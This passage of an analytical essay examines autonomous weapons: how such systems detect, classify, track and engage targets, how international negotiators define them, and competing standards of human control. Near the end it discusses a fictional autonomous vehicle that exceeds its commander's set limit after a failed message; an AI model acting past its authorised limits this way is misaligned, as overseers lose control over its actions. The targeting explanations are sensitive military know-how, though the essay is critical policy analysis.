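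One good judgement by Stanislav Petrov, which people often cite to defend human control of nuclear weapons, does not show that people are reliable under pressure. Petrov was a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a satellite system reported incoming American missiles. He judged that a real attack would hardly begin with so few missiles, and correctly reported a false alarm. But the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner despite having accurate data.

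A better reason is that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. A country with missile submarines can still retaliate after an attack, so it loses comparatively little by waiting for a person to decide, while a mistaken launch could kill millions of people. Holding the leader to account afterwards would do very little for anyone, so the case for human control here depends almost entirely on preventing a mistaken launch.

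### Where tight control works

An operating room is a good place to keep a robot under control because nobody there is trying to make it fail. The patient lies still, the staff know who everybody is, and the surgeon can usually pause. The control signals travel along a cable across the room. Bomb-disposal teams have a more dangerous job, but they can clear the street first and take their time. The Dallas police faced an armed opponent, but they had cornered him and could choose when to act.

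In war the enemy works against all of these advantages. It can jam the link, attack faster than people can react, and fight in places full of civilians. How much this matters varies widely between operations. An air force that plans to bomb a bridge may have days to study the target, and a robot that clears mines behind the front may have a good link.

One advantage can also make up for the lack of another. A ship's crew has almost no time to stop an incoming missile, but over empty sea there may be nobody else for the ship's gun to hit. Leaders deciding on a nuclear launch may have only minutes, but governments spend heavily on protected communications so that a person can still give the order.

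Control is hardest to keep when all of these advantages are missing, as when a weapon searches for vehicles in an inhabited town, beyond radio contact. The army can name the commander who authorised the launch, which formally satisfies the institutional argument. But the commander cannot intervene once the weapon is out of contact, so any real control has to come from what the commander knew before the launch about how the weapon would select a target.

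## How a weapon identifies, tracks and fires without an operator

People do much of the selecting before an autonomous weapon is launched. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, the alliance's governing council first approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts then locate and describe specific targets, other staff check the intelligence and the law, and the commander approves a ranked list. Just before attacking, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes this as gradually narrowing a pool of candidates, with no single moment when somebody selects a target. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, NATO has a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

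An autonomous weapon takes over the end of the targeting process. Sari considers a weapon that could carry out the whole process unrealistic for now, because it would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre and software that could judge how far to trust a source. So people choose a category of target, such as a type of armoured vehicle, and the weapon searches for targets that fit. The American think tank CNAS (2021) lists the tasks that the US military automated over the years, including finding and tracking possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and steering a missile on its final approach. Some weapons eventually combined all of these tasks.

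### From the sensor to the strike

A sensor turns some physical trace of the surroundings into numbers. Radar measures echoes, a heat camera measures infrared radiation, and a radio receiver picks up other people's transmissions. These measurements do not yet identify any objects. Every sensor has its own weaknesses. Fog affects a camera more than a radar, rocks that have been in the sun all day can look as warm as engines, and a receiver detects nothing if the enemy stops transmitting. Smoke, camouflage and jamming degrade the measurements further. Later steps rely entirely on these measurements, so they can do little to correct bad ones.

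Detection software then looks for anything that stands out from the background, such as a warm shape on cool ground or an echo stronger than those from the waves. It produces a list of objects and their positions but doesn't identify them. Engineers set the threshold for how much an object must stand out. If it is too low, the list fills up with birds and wave crests, and if it is too high, the software misses small or distant objects. Rain and rough seas make both mistakes more likely. An object missed at this stage never reaches the classifier, so the classifier's accuracy figures don't include it.

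To classify a detected object, the weapon compares it with one or more target profiles and gives it a label and usually a score for how well it fits. Some weapons use a stored library. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, compares the signals it receives with those of known air-defence systems. Others use features that software has learned from examples. The maker of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, says the bomb uses deep learning to learn what a type of target looks like before the strike. Sari points out that learned features are proxies for what makes something a permissible target. A long tube on a tracked chassis, for example, may be a good sign of a self-propelled gun, but it isn't the reason anyone is allowed to attack one.

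An inflatable decoy can match a weapon's target profile for a tank, while a real tank hidden under branches does not. A classifier trained to recognise only tanks, lorries and cars may also give an unfamiliar object, such as a combine harvester, whichever of those labels fits best. Engineers can add an "unknown" category, but then they have to decide how strange an object must be to go into it. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) notes that newer sensors, including infrared cameras, make a wider variety of target profiles possible. Many of the newer targets, such as a fighter's pick-up truck, are harder to tell apart from civilian objects than an anti-ship missile in flight.

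Tracking joins separate sightings of an object into a path. The software keeps an estimate of the object's position, *x*, and its speed, *v*. In one of the simplest methods, each new measurement, *z*, which arrives after a time *t*, leads to the following calculation:

1. Predict the new position: *p* = *x* + *vt*.
2. Compare the prediction with the measurement: *d* = *z* − *p*.
3. Correct the position to *p* + *ad* and the speed to *v* + *bd*/*t*.

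The numbers *a* and *b* set how much the software corrects its predicted position and speed when a measurement differs from the prediction. Suppose a lorry is 100 metres along a road and moving at 10 metres per second. The software predicts that it will be at 110 metres one second later, but the sensor then measures 114. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 112 metres and 10.8 metres per second. With larger values, the track follows a real change of speed sooner but also follows the sensor's errors more closely.

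The software also has to match each measurement to an object, usually by choosing the measurement closest to the object's predicted position. This goes wrong when two vehicles pass each other or when one disappears behind a building. The software can continue on predictions alone for a short time, but a vehicle that moves at up to 10 metres per second and has been out of sight for 20 seconds could be anywhere within 200 metres of where it was last seen. If the software then picks up the wrong vehicle and doesn't classify it again, it could apply the old label "tank" to a passing car.

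The weapon's computer checks each possible target against a list of conditions written by people. The list might require a match score above 0.9, a position inside the assigned area, a time before noon and no signal from a friendly transponder. If several objects qualify, another rule ranks them. The output is an instruction to fire, wait or break off. Computers compare numbers reliably, so they seldom misapply these conditions. Errors occur when somebody enters the wrong coordinates or when the list leaves out something important. For example, if no condition covers people near a target vehicle, the weapon will fire whether or not a crowd has gathered around the vehicle.

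A weapon that survives its own strike can scan the target again, then stop, fire again or move on. A loitering munition destroys itself in the strike, so another sensor or a person has to check the result. Smoke may hide the damage, and a wreck may still match the target profile closely enough to trigger a second shot. Mistaken identity is particularly hard to detect this way, because a sensor that misidentified a bus as a troop carrier before the strike may well show a destroyed troop carrier afterwards. Unless somebody examines the wreck, the strike is recorded as a success and the next weapon uses the same profile.

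### Why an accurate classifier can still hit the wrong things

These errors matter more when real targets are rare. The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real weapon. Suppose that 2% of the objects a weapon sees are real targets. Its classifier recognises 95% of the targets and wrongly accepts 1% of everything else, and the weapon fires at whatever the classifier accepts. Out of 10,000 objects, the results would be:

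| | Accepted as targets | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other objects | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The weapon engages 288 objects, and 98 of them, about a third, are the wrong targets. Wrong engagements make up 0.98% of all objects seen, and correct ones make up 1.9%.

Yet the classifier labels 9,892 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98.9%. This figure is high mainly because almost all the objects are not targets and the classifier usually rejects those. A useless classifier that rejected every object would score 98%. Someone deciding whether to launch the weapon needs to know how many of the objects the classifier accepts are real targets, which overall accuracy does not measure.

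How often a weapon engages the wrong object depends on where it is used as well as on its software. If half the objects were real targets, as they might be on a test range, the same classifier would be wrong in only about 1% of its engagements. If one object in 500 were a target, it would be wrong in about 84%. This is one reason a ship's gun over open water, where almost anything flying straight at the ship at missile speed is a missile, is so different from a munition that searches for a few vehicles in a busy town.

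Engineers would have to cut the software's rate of wrong acceptances tenfold, from 1% to about 0.1%, to bring wrong engagements down to 5% in the original example. They could require a higher match score, but the weapon would then miss more real targets. Requiring two matches would help only to a limited extent, because a harvester that resembles a gun in one picture will probably resemble it in the next. It would cut wrong acceptances to 0.01% only if the mistakes on each look were independent.

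The example treats all wrong engagements as equal, whether the weapon attacks a rock or a school bus. It also leaves out the later conditions in the release rule, which might prevent some of these attacks.

### What the operators of real systems do

The Phalanx, a ship's gun, has been in service since 1980. In automatic mode it identifies, tracks and fires on targets by itself, and Sari notes that it also assesses the result. The crew's most important decision is probably when to use that mode, because they may have information that the gun's system lacks, such as that a friendly helicopter is due back in ten minutes.

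The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung developed for South Korea's border with the North, uses cameras to detect and track human intruders rather than missiles. Public accounts conflict on whether it can also fire by itself or a soldier watching the camera images must always decide. If a soldier decides, the gun automates only the steps up to tracking. Classifying targets is also harder for the SGR-A1 than for the Phalanx, because a defector trying to surrender may look much like an attacking soldier on a heat camera.

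Operators of the Harpy do nearly all their work before launch. They choose the area, the library of radar signals and how certain a match has to be, but they do not need to know where any radar is. The munition flies to the area and circles while it listens for signals. When one matches, it dives at the source. According to one account cited by Sari, it can search for two and a half hours. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off its attack, so a radar crew that suspects one is near can save itself by switching off. This may still satisfy the attacker, since a radar that is off cannot guide missiles at aircraft. The signal is good evidence that the source is a radar, but it cannot be used to identify who is nearby.

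Operators of the SPICE-250 normally choose a type of target and assign each bomb a specific target before release. In 2019 its maker, Rafael, said that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb can hit something else if it fails to find its assigned target. Rafael also mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. So whether the bomb is a homing weapon or an autonomous one might depend on which air force uses it.

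Many small drones now have a feature called target lock. The pilot flies the drone by video, marks a vehicle on the screen, and lets the software follow it during the final dive. This is useful in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link near the target. The software may just follow a patch of the picture without identifying what is in it. If the patch slides onto a shadow or a neighbouring vehicle, the software may not detect the error. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack if someone unexpectedly walks into view.

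The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported its use against retreating forces in March 2020 and said it had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. That phrase describes what the munition could do, but doesn't establish that software chose the targets on that occasion, because an operator can also direct a Kargu-2.

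Sari argues that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the Kargu-2 developed its own targets, checked the intelligence on them and approved them as lawful. That is a good answer to the claim that the Kargu-2 ran the whole targeting process. But to count as an autonomous weapon, it would only need to search an area, match what it detected to a profile and attack.

Anews notes that public information does not always establish how much humans were involved in a particular attack. A munition's wreckage usually shows its model but not which mode it was in. To determine the mode, investigators would need the mission settings, the munition's own records or a truthful account from the operator.

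### Three definitions

Any rule about these weapons has to specify which ones it covers, and governments have disagreed about this for years. Under the January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if an operator can activate it and then leave it to select and engage targets. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, notes that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The directive covers both categories, and the text annotated by CNAS (2023) expressly includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

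The ICRC's definition is almost the same: weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. In 2015 the ICRC explained that "select" included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Some governments wanted a stricter meaning. In 2018 Britain argued that systems such as the Phalanx can detect a target from parameters set by a person but cannot detect and select one through their own reasoning. Probably no weapon in service would meet a definition like that, since people write the target profiles for all of them.

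The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft from the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adds a third verb, covering weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target". In *Make It or Break It*, Laura Varella (2025) reported that delegations had disagreed about "identify" for much of a week that September. Some took it to mean recognising objects that match a profile, while others took it to mean creating the profile. The ICRC warned that the second meaning could limit the definition to weapons that can set their own profiles, which many autonomous weapons cannot do. Sari counts five meanings of "identify" in the group's discussions, ranging from detecting an object to judging that it is a lawful target.

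Delegations also argued over whether to join the verbs with "and" or "or". With "and", a weapon meets the definition only if it performs all the functions by itself. Supporters of "and" wanted to avoid regulating homing missiles and other weapons that armies already use lawfully. Opponents feared that a manufacturer could escape the definition by adding a person who approves whatever the machine proposes. Sari would return to "select and engage", with "select" covering everything from identification to the final choice. He thinks this would deal with the problem of nominal approval, but it is not obvious why. A weapon that waits for a person to click would still fall outside the definition, because even a thoughtless click is human intervention.

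The word "lethal" in the group's title caused another dispute. Varella lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that wanted to keep it. Brazil, Norway, Switzerland and others replied that the law of war doesn't classify weapons by whether they kill, and that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not one of its characteristics. A compromise draft kept the word but added that a weapon would count even if someone could use it without killing anyone.

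### "Is capable of"

The group's definition is in paragraph 25 of its final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, explained that the group understood the words "is capable of" to govern everything that follows them, according to an automatic UN transcript. The definition therefore depends on what a system can do, regardless of its original purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

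Defining an autonomous weapon by what it can do makes the definition harder to avoid. A Phalanx counts even while its crew approves every shot, because it can also fire automatically. A company cannot get a loitering munition excluded by calling it a surveillance drone or describing its autonomous mode as an emergency backup. Nobody would have to prove what the Kargu-2 did in Libya to decide whether it is an autonomous weapon.

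The definition's disadvantage is that it covers many weapons that people nearly always control directly. This is less serious than it sounds because a weapon that meets the definition is not automatically banned, as several delegations stressed during the talks. Capability can also be hard to check, which is a more practical problem. Two drones may look identical and carry the same camera and computer, but only one may have the software to search for targets, and its owner could install that software on the other in an afternoon.

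People always contribute something to the selection of targets, so the group also had to decide how much they could contribute before a weapon fell outside the definition. Under its June 2026 draft, a weapon still counts if a person has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

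The phrase "group of targets" could be read broadly enough to defeat the rule, because "all the tanks in this valley" is arguably a group. In den Bosch therefore put on record that the expression, by then "specific group of targets", means a group that people themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. Giving a weapon a category of targets and letting it work out which to attack does not take the weapon outside the definition. For example, officers who watch six tanks park at a crossroads and send a weapon to destroy those six have chosen a specific group. If they instead send it to destroy any tanks in the valley, the weapon chooses which tanks to attack.

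This distinction is clear when the officers give the order but may no longer hold at the time of the strike. If two of the six tanks drive away and two others arrive, a weapon that recognises only the type of tank is as likely to attack the new tanks as the original ones. The officers' group has then become a class in practice, unless the weapon can tell individual tanks apart or has tracked them continuously.

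The exclusion can also conflict with "is capable of". If a crew sends a Harpy against one radar they have already located, the Harpy counts because it is capable of searching for itself. But under the June wording it seems not to count, because people have determined the specific target. In den Bosch told delegations to read the provisions together, and said the definition includes any system with the capability when someone uses it. That suggests the Harpy would count, though a government could still argue otherwise. Türkiye, for instance, said on the same occasion that it regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

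### A mine, a missile and a drone with a locked target

The ICRC counts a contact mine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, but Sari does not think a mine selects anything. He argues that selecting, in ordinary English, means choosing between alternatives according to some criteria. A mine typically has no criteria for telling targets apart and makes no comparison, but reacts to whatever touches it. The Harpy, by contrast, searches for targets and checks what it finds against its library.

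Sari is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but it is not clear that the Harpy fits it much better than a mine does. A Harpy that dives at the first matching signal has checked that signal against a standard without comparing the radar with any other. A mine that ignores anything lighter than a car does the same with a much cruder standard. Some anti-vehicle mines have sensors that distinguish between types of vehicle, which narrows the difference further. If the definition is meant to cover weapons whose users don't know what they will hit, the ICRC has good reason to include mines. The expert group has largely avoided the question because the convention already has a protocol on mines and booby-traps.

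A homing missile is easier to classify if a person has chosen its target. The American HARM, for example, can home in on a radar that the crew picked before launch. Its sensor improves its aim, but the crew chose the target, so a HARM used this way falls outside all three definitions. Some missiles lock on only after launch, when they are already near the target. The United States argues that these are no different from missiles whose targets are picked before launch, because the operator generally fires one in circumstances where it should find the intended target. That argument is reasonable if there is one ship in the area and the missile arrives within a minute, but less convincing if there are several ships and the missile takes longer.

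Sari accepts that the boundary can move. If the crew widens the settings so that the missile may attack any member of a class within a search area, it does much the same job as a Harpy. Some delegations worried in March 2026 that the draft definition would therefore cover fire-and-forget missiles that armies already use lawfully. The sentence about specific targets keeps the ordinary use of such missiles outside the definition, but a missile with a wide search setting seems to belong inside it, since its user does not know which object it will hit.

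A drone with target lock works at first like an ordinary homing missile. The pilot has picked one vehicle, and the software only has to follow it. The drone would be semi-autonomous under the American directive and would fall outside the ICRC's and the expert group's definitions of an autonomous weapon. If the software switches by mistake to the car behind, the drone hits something nobody chose, but this tracking error does not make it an autonomous weapon.

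The answer depends on what the drone is designed to do when it loses the lock. If it flies straight on, returns to base or destroys itself, only the pilot has chosen a target. But if it searches for another vehicle of the same type and attacks that, it selects its own target, and under the expert group's wording it counts as an autonomous weapon even on flights where the lock holds. The pilot may be unable to tell whether the drone is still following the original target or has switched to another, because the video has already cut out.

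## What counts as human control of a weapon

A drone that searches for a second vehicle after losing the first is an autonomous weapon under the expert group's definition, but the definition does not ban it. Whether an army may use it depends on how much control people must keep over such weapons. Governments in Geneva, philosophers and military researchers have proposed several standards for this control, which use similar words but would allow quite different weapons.

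### Meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, has promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" for years. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, based the idea on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

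Roff and Moyes's standard also applies to weapons that are not autonomous. A weapon that fires only when its operator clicks a button fails the standard if the operator clicks without understanding what the weapon is about to hit.

Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the place where they will use it. They should be able to judge, act and intervene in time. Somebody should also be accountable.

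Article 36 also worried that governments could define "attack" too broadly. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack, so a commander has to make a legal judgement about each one. If a government could count a month of searching across a whole province as a single attack, one judgement at the start would cover every strike, and the law would still formally require human judgement but very little of it.

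The phrase "meaningful human control" is deliberately loose. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* treats it as a placeholder for the recognition that people need some capacity for control. China has also told the expert group that these weapons must stay under meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published at the US military academy at West Point. States that agree on the phrase may therefore still disagree about a particular weapon.

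In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined human control more exactly. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) summarise their account in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. A system must track the relevant human reasons, and its results must be traceable to a human who understood what the system could do.

Tracking means that the machine's behaviour changes when the reasons for and against an attack change. Suppose the crew of a radar surrenders but leaves the radar switched on. The surrender is a strong reason not to strike, but a Harpy will still dive at the signal. It fails the tracking condition even if its operators chose a small area and understood the munition perfectly. A future machine that reliably recognised surrender, nearby civilians and everything else that mattered would meet the condition even with nobody watching. Article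 36's list would still rule it out if nobody could intervene in time.

It is hard to test whether a weapon tracks reasons. If every tracked vehicle with a long tube on a test range is an enemy gun, a weapon that recognises tubes behaves exactly like one that responds to the reason for attacking guns. The tracing condition, at least in this summary, also does not specify who has to understand the machine. A factory engineer's understanding might be enough, whereas Article 36 wants the user to have accurate information.

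### "Appropriate" and "context-appropriate"

The United States rejects any fixed standard of control. Its Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that what is appropriate varies with the weapon, the mission and the particular function within a weapon. For example, a system that defends against drones during a heavy attack may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

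This flexibility is sensible, and the policy is in one way broader than the others. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it could rule out a homing missile whose controls are too confusing for good judgement. The expert group's rules would not cover that case. But the policy's wording does not identify any weapon that would fail, and the department that wants the weapon also decides, after an internal review, what level of judgement is appropriate for it.

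In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A commander who sincerely but wrongly believed that a classifier worked well would have acted in good faith. The same commander would lack control under Article 36's list, because the information about the classifier was wrong. The word "care" might narrow the difference between the two standards if it obliged the commander to check how well the classifier worked.

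The expert group's December 2025 draft used the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whose meaning governments had already disputed. Varella (2025) records in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* that Britain understood judgement as deciding where, when and how to use a weapon, and control as the means of intervening and limiting its effects. South Africa understood control as direct operation of the weapon, with human oversight throughout targeting. Britain's reading might allow a munition that searches beyond radio contact, but South Africa's would exclude it. These differences support the United States' objection that governments did not mean the same thing by such phrases.

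Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), also objected that the draft told states to ensure human control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack it. The draft did prohibit using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, which would cover some of the weapons that inherently lack human control.

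In September 2026 the group changed the phrase to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer described "control". According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the change because the earlier wording suggested continuous supervision of the weapon. Britain argued that human control is only one of several kinds of control that may be necessary. Portugal maintained that control must be inherently human. In a statement to the same session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch also asked for "human" to describe both "control" and "judgment".

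The change could matter for a munition whose software stops it from leaving a set area. Under the old wording, a government would have to show that a person controlled the munition through this boundary. Under the new wording, it could argue that the boundary itself was sufficient control, as long as a person exercised judgement somewhere.

The difference is small if the rest of the text makes clear that people exercise the control, and Greece accepted the change because it thought the text made this clear. But the draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh feared that this might make their involvement remote or procedural. Just before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said for the record that the new phrase sets no standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript of that evening.

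### Limits set before launch

The measures that accompany these phrases probably matter more than the phrases. The ICRC told the September session that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. They can exercise much of this control over its effects before launch, by limiting what the weapon may do. Germany and Australia have taken a similar view. Varella reports that Russia also counts limits on targets, time and area as forms of control, but wants each state to choose its own methods.

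The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS listed five measures:

1. People operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
2. The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
3. The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
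4. People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.
5. The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects, to reduce the risk to civilians.

Limits on a weapon's target type, area and operating time partly make up for what a commander cannot know at launch. A commander who knows only that the weapon will strike an armoured vehicle in a particular valley before noon can still find out who else will be in the valley.

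The limits work only if the facts behind them stay true. In September the ICRC asked the group to confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. But a farmhouse may be a military objective only while fighters are using it. If they leave an hour after launch, a weapon sent against it may destroy a civilian home. Human Rights Watch argued in 2025 that people should exercise control at the time of an attack rather than long before it, because they have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a situation that changes quickly.

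A munition that nobody can recall could satisfy the measure on deactivation by destroying itself when its fuel runs out. This protects people who might have found it later, but not those it attacks in the meantime. Even an off-switch helps only if the operator has enough time to press it, as Human Rights Watch also pointed out.

None of the measures sets a maximum area or duration, so a government could draw the perimeter around a whole province. The ICRC considered the measures a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. Canada did not regard them as obligations that all had to be met together. Bangladesh objected that expressions such as "can limit" might make essential safeguards optional.

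The final report kept the requirement of control but removed references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Without the reference to design, the text puts less pressure on manufacturers to build in a way of setting the limits, which a commander may be unable to add later. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said afterwards that the report still requires people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, according to the United Nations transcript.

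The draft at the start of the last session included the limits on target types, area and duration and the measure on deactivation. Human Rights Watch does not list them among the losses, so they probably survived in some form. The rule about mission parameters was still in the text on the final evening, when Türkiye recorded its understanding that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters a human has already authorised. The reference to the number of engagements is less likely to have survived. The chair's revisions that week had dropped it, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it back. Neither Human Rights Watch's list nor the chair's summary mentions the outcome.

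### Why the number of engagements matters

Limits on area and time reduce mistakes without any improvement in the software, as another invented example shows. An army sends a group of munitions to destroy armoured vehicles within 40 square kilometres over eight hours. The area contains 200 vehicles that are not targets, and another 200 arrive during the search. The munitions assess each vehicle once, wrongly accept 1% of the non-targets and attack everything they accept. The expected number of wrongful engagements is:

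error rate × (non-targets present + non-targets arriving) = 0.01 × (200 + 200) = 4

Now suppose the commander restricts the munitions to 2 square kilometres and two hours. With a twentieth of the area, only 10 non-targets are present at the start. If arrivals are proportional to both area and time, they fall to 200 × 1/20 × 1/4 = 2.5. The expected number of wrongful engagements becomes:

0.01 × (10 + 2.5) = 0.125

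That is an average of one wrongful engagement in every eight missions, instead of four in each. Real traffic would not fall in proportion to the area, because vehicles enter by crossing the boundary, which shrinks more slowly than the area does. If arrivals depended on the length of the boundary, about 11 vehicles would arrive and the expected number of wrongful engagements per mission would be 0.21. A main road through the smaller area could raise that number further, so the commander needs to know something about the place as well as its size.

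These averages do not show how the mistakes are distributed. If the munitions' errors are independent, the chance that they wrongly attack more than three of a dozen vehicles is well under one in 100,000. But vehicles in the same place often have a lot in common. Local farmers may all use a make of harvester that the software mistakes for a gun, or a snowfall may change how everything looks to the sensor.

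Suppose the software makes no mistakes on 99 missions out of 100 but accepts every vehicle as a target on the other one. The average error rate is still 1%, and the expected number of wrongful engagements in the small area is still 0.125. But when the software fails, the munitions attack all the non-targets, about a dozen vehicles in the small area. In the larger area they would attack 400, if there were enough munitions.

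A cap of three engagements would limit the damage to three vehicles in either area, whatever had gone wrong with the software, so the phrase "number of engagements" would not be redundant in a rule that already limits area and duration. The cap has to apply to the whole operation because, although each loitering munition can make only one mistake, a hundred of them running the same software can all make the same one. Somebody also has to examine the first strikes before authorising more, or the cap will only delay the next mistakes.

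The cap will sometimes stop the munitions when they are working properly and real targets remain. An army accepts this limit on every successful mission to reduce the damage on a rare bad one, and may be tempted to raise the cap after a few successes. But 50 missions without a mistake would be weak evidence against a fault that appears once in 100 missions.

### Scoring control

Nayak and colleagues tried to turn meaningful human control into a number. Their proposal is for cyber weapons, software that attacks other computers, but the five things they score could apply to physical weapons too:

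- Understanding (*U*): how well the state that uses the weapon has worked out its behaviour beforehand.
- Prediction (*P*): whether the state can list the possible targets in advance.
- Override (*O*): whether a designated operator can abort at any moment. A weapon scores 0.5 if aborting depends on a communications link that may fail.
- Time (*T*): how long people have between being able to see an action and being unable to reverse it. The score runs from 0, if the two happen at once, to 1, if people have hours or more.
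- Audit (*A*): whether a body outside the unit that used the weapon can review a record of each action.

Each item scores between 0 and 1, and the total is a weighted sum:

control = 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*

The pass mark depends on the probability, *p*, that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian, and on the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, *R*:

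pass mark = 0.70*p* + 0.30(1 − 1/*R*)

With *p* at 0.85 and *R* at 15, the pass mark is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875. It comes from a hypothetical borderline weapon that scores about 0.93 on override and 0.85 on everything else. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that no court has adopted a ratio of 15 and that their weights are illustrative. The pass mark also rises as a target becomes more likely to be civilian, which is odd because an attacker who thinks a target is 85% likely to be civilian should not attack it at all, however good the controls are.

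A high score on one item can offset a failure on another. Nayak and colleagues describe a weapon that scores 0.60 on override and 1 on everything else. Its total of 0.88 passes, although its override score is far below the borderline weapon's 0.93.

A weapon that scores 0 on time and 1 on everything else also passes, with a total of 0.90, which is a worse result. Its operator can press the off-switch at any moment, but the damage is irreversible by the time anyone can see it. Adding the scores treats override and time as independently valuable, but an override is useless without time to use it.

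Nayak and colleagues therefore recommend checking each item against its own minimum as well as checking the total. This solves the problem, but any weapon that reaches every minimum also reaches the pass mark, so the total is not needed to decide whether a weapon passes. The total might still help to rank weapons that have failed.

One study scored 11 cyber operations that governments or security companies had attributed to states. All 11 failed, with totals from 0.19 to 0.66. Each also fell short on all five items, so the result does not depend on how the items are weighted. A hypothetical defensive system passed with 0.91, but it failed when a language model applied the same criteria in three separate runs, scoring it 0.80 to 0.82.

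The formula also makes no allowance for context beyond the type of target. A tank's active protection system would score almost nothing on time and probably very little on override, since nobody can stop an individual shot. Even with full marks for everything else, it would total little more than 0.6. Yet few people object to a system that shoots down rockets just before they hit a tank. Nayak and colleagues see this problem with cyber defences, which often lack an override because their value lies in their speed, and suggest that defensive systems may need a separate threshold.

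### Whether tight control defeats the purpose

Some military researchers think control is the wrong requirement and would replace it with command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) consider it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to satisfy a demand for control. They argue that constant oversight gives up the speed that makes these systems useful and depends on radio links that an enemy will try to break.

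"Meaningful human command" is based on "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the limits, then lets subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Under meaningful human command, the subordinate may be a machine, and it may pass parts of the task to other machines. Devitt had earlier used "meaningful human command" for something closer to limits set in advance, modelled on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care.

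Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional ground vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves after finding out. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the initiative one would want from a human subordinate.

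This works well for an ambulance, since waiting by the tree could have killed the patient, but it is much less suitable for a weapon. Suppose a commander sends a munition to destroy a missile launcher in a particular valley. The launcher drives over the ridge, the radio link fails, and the munition follows because it was sent to destroy the launcher. Nobody has considered who lives in the next valley. The December draft's rule on mission parameters would forbid this, unless somebody successfully argued that the change was not significant. The commander could instead authorise the munition in advance to follow its target for up to two kilometres. This would only widen the limit, and the commander would have to assess the people in the wider area before launch.

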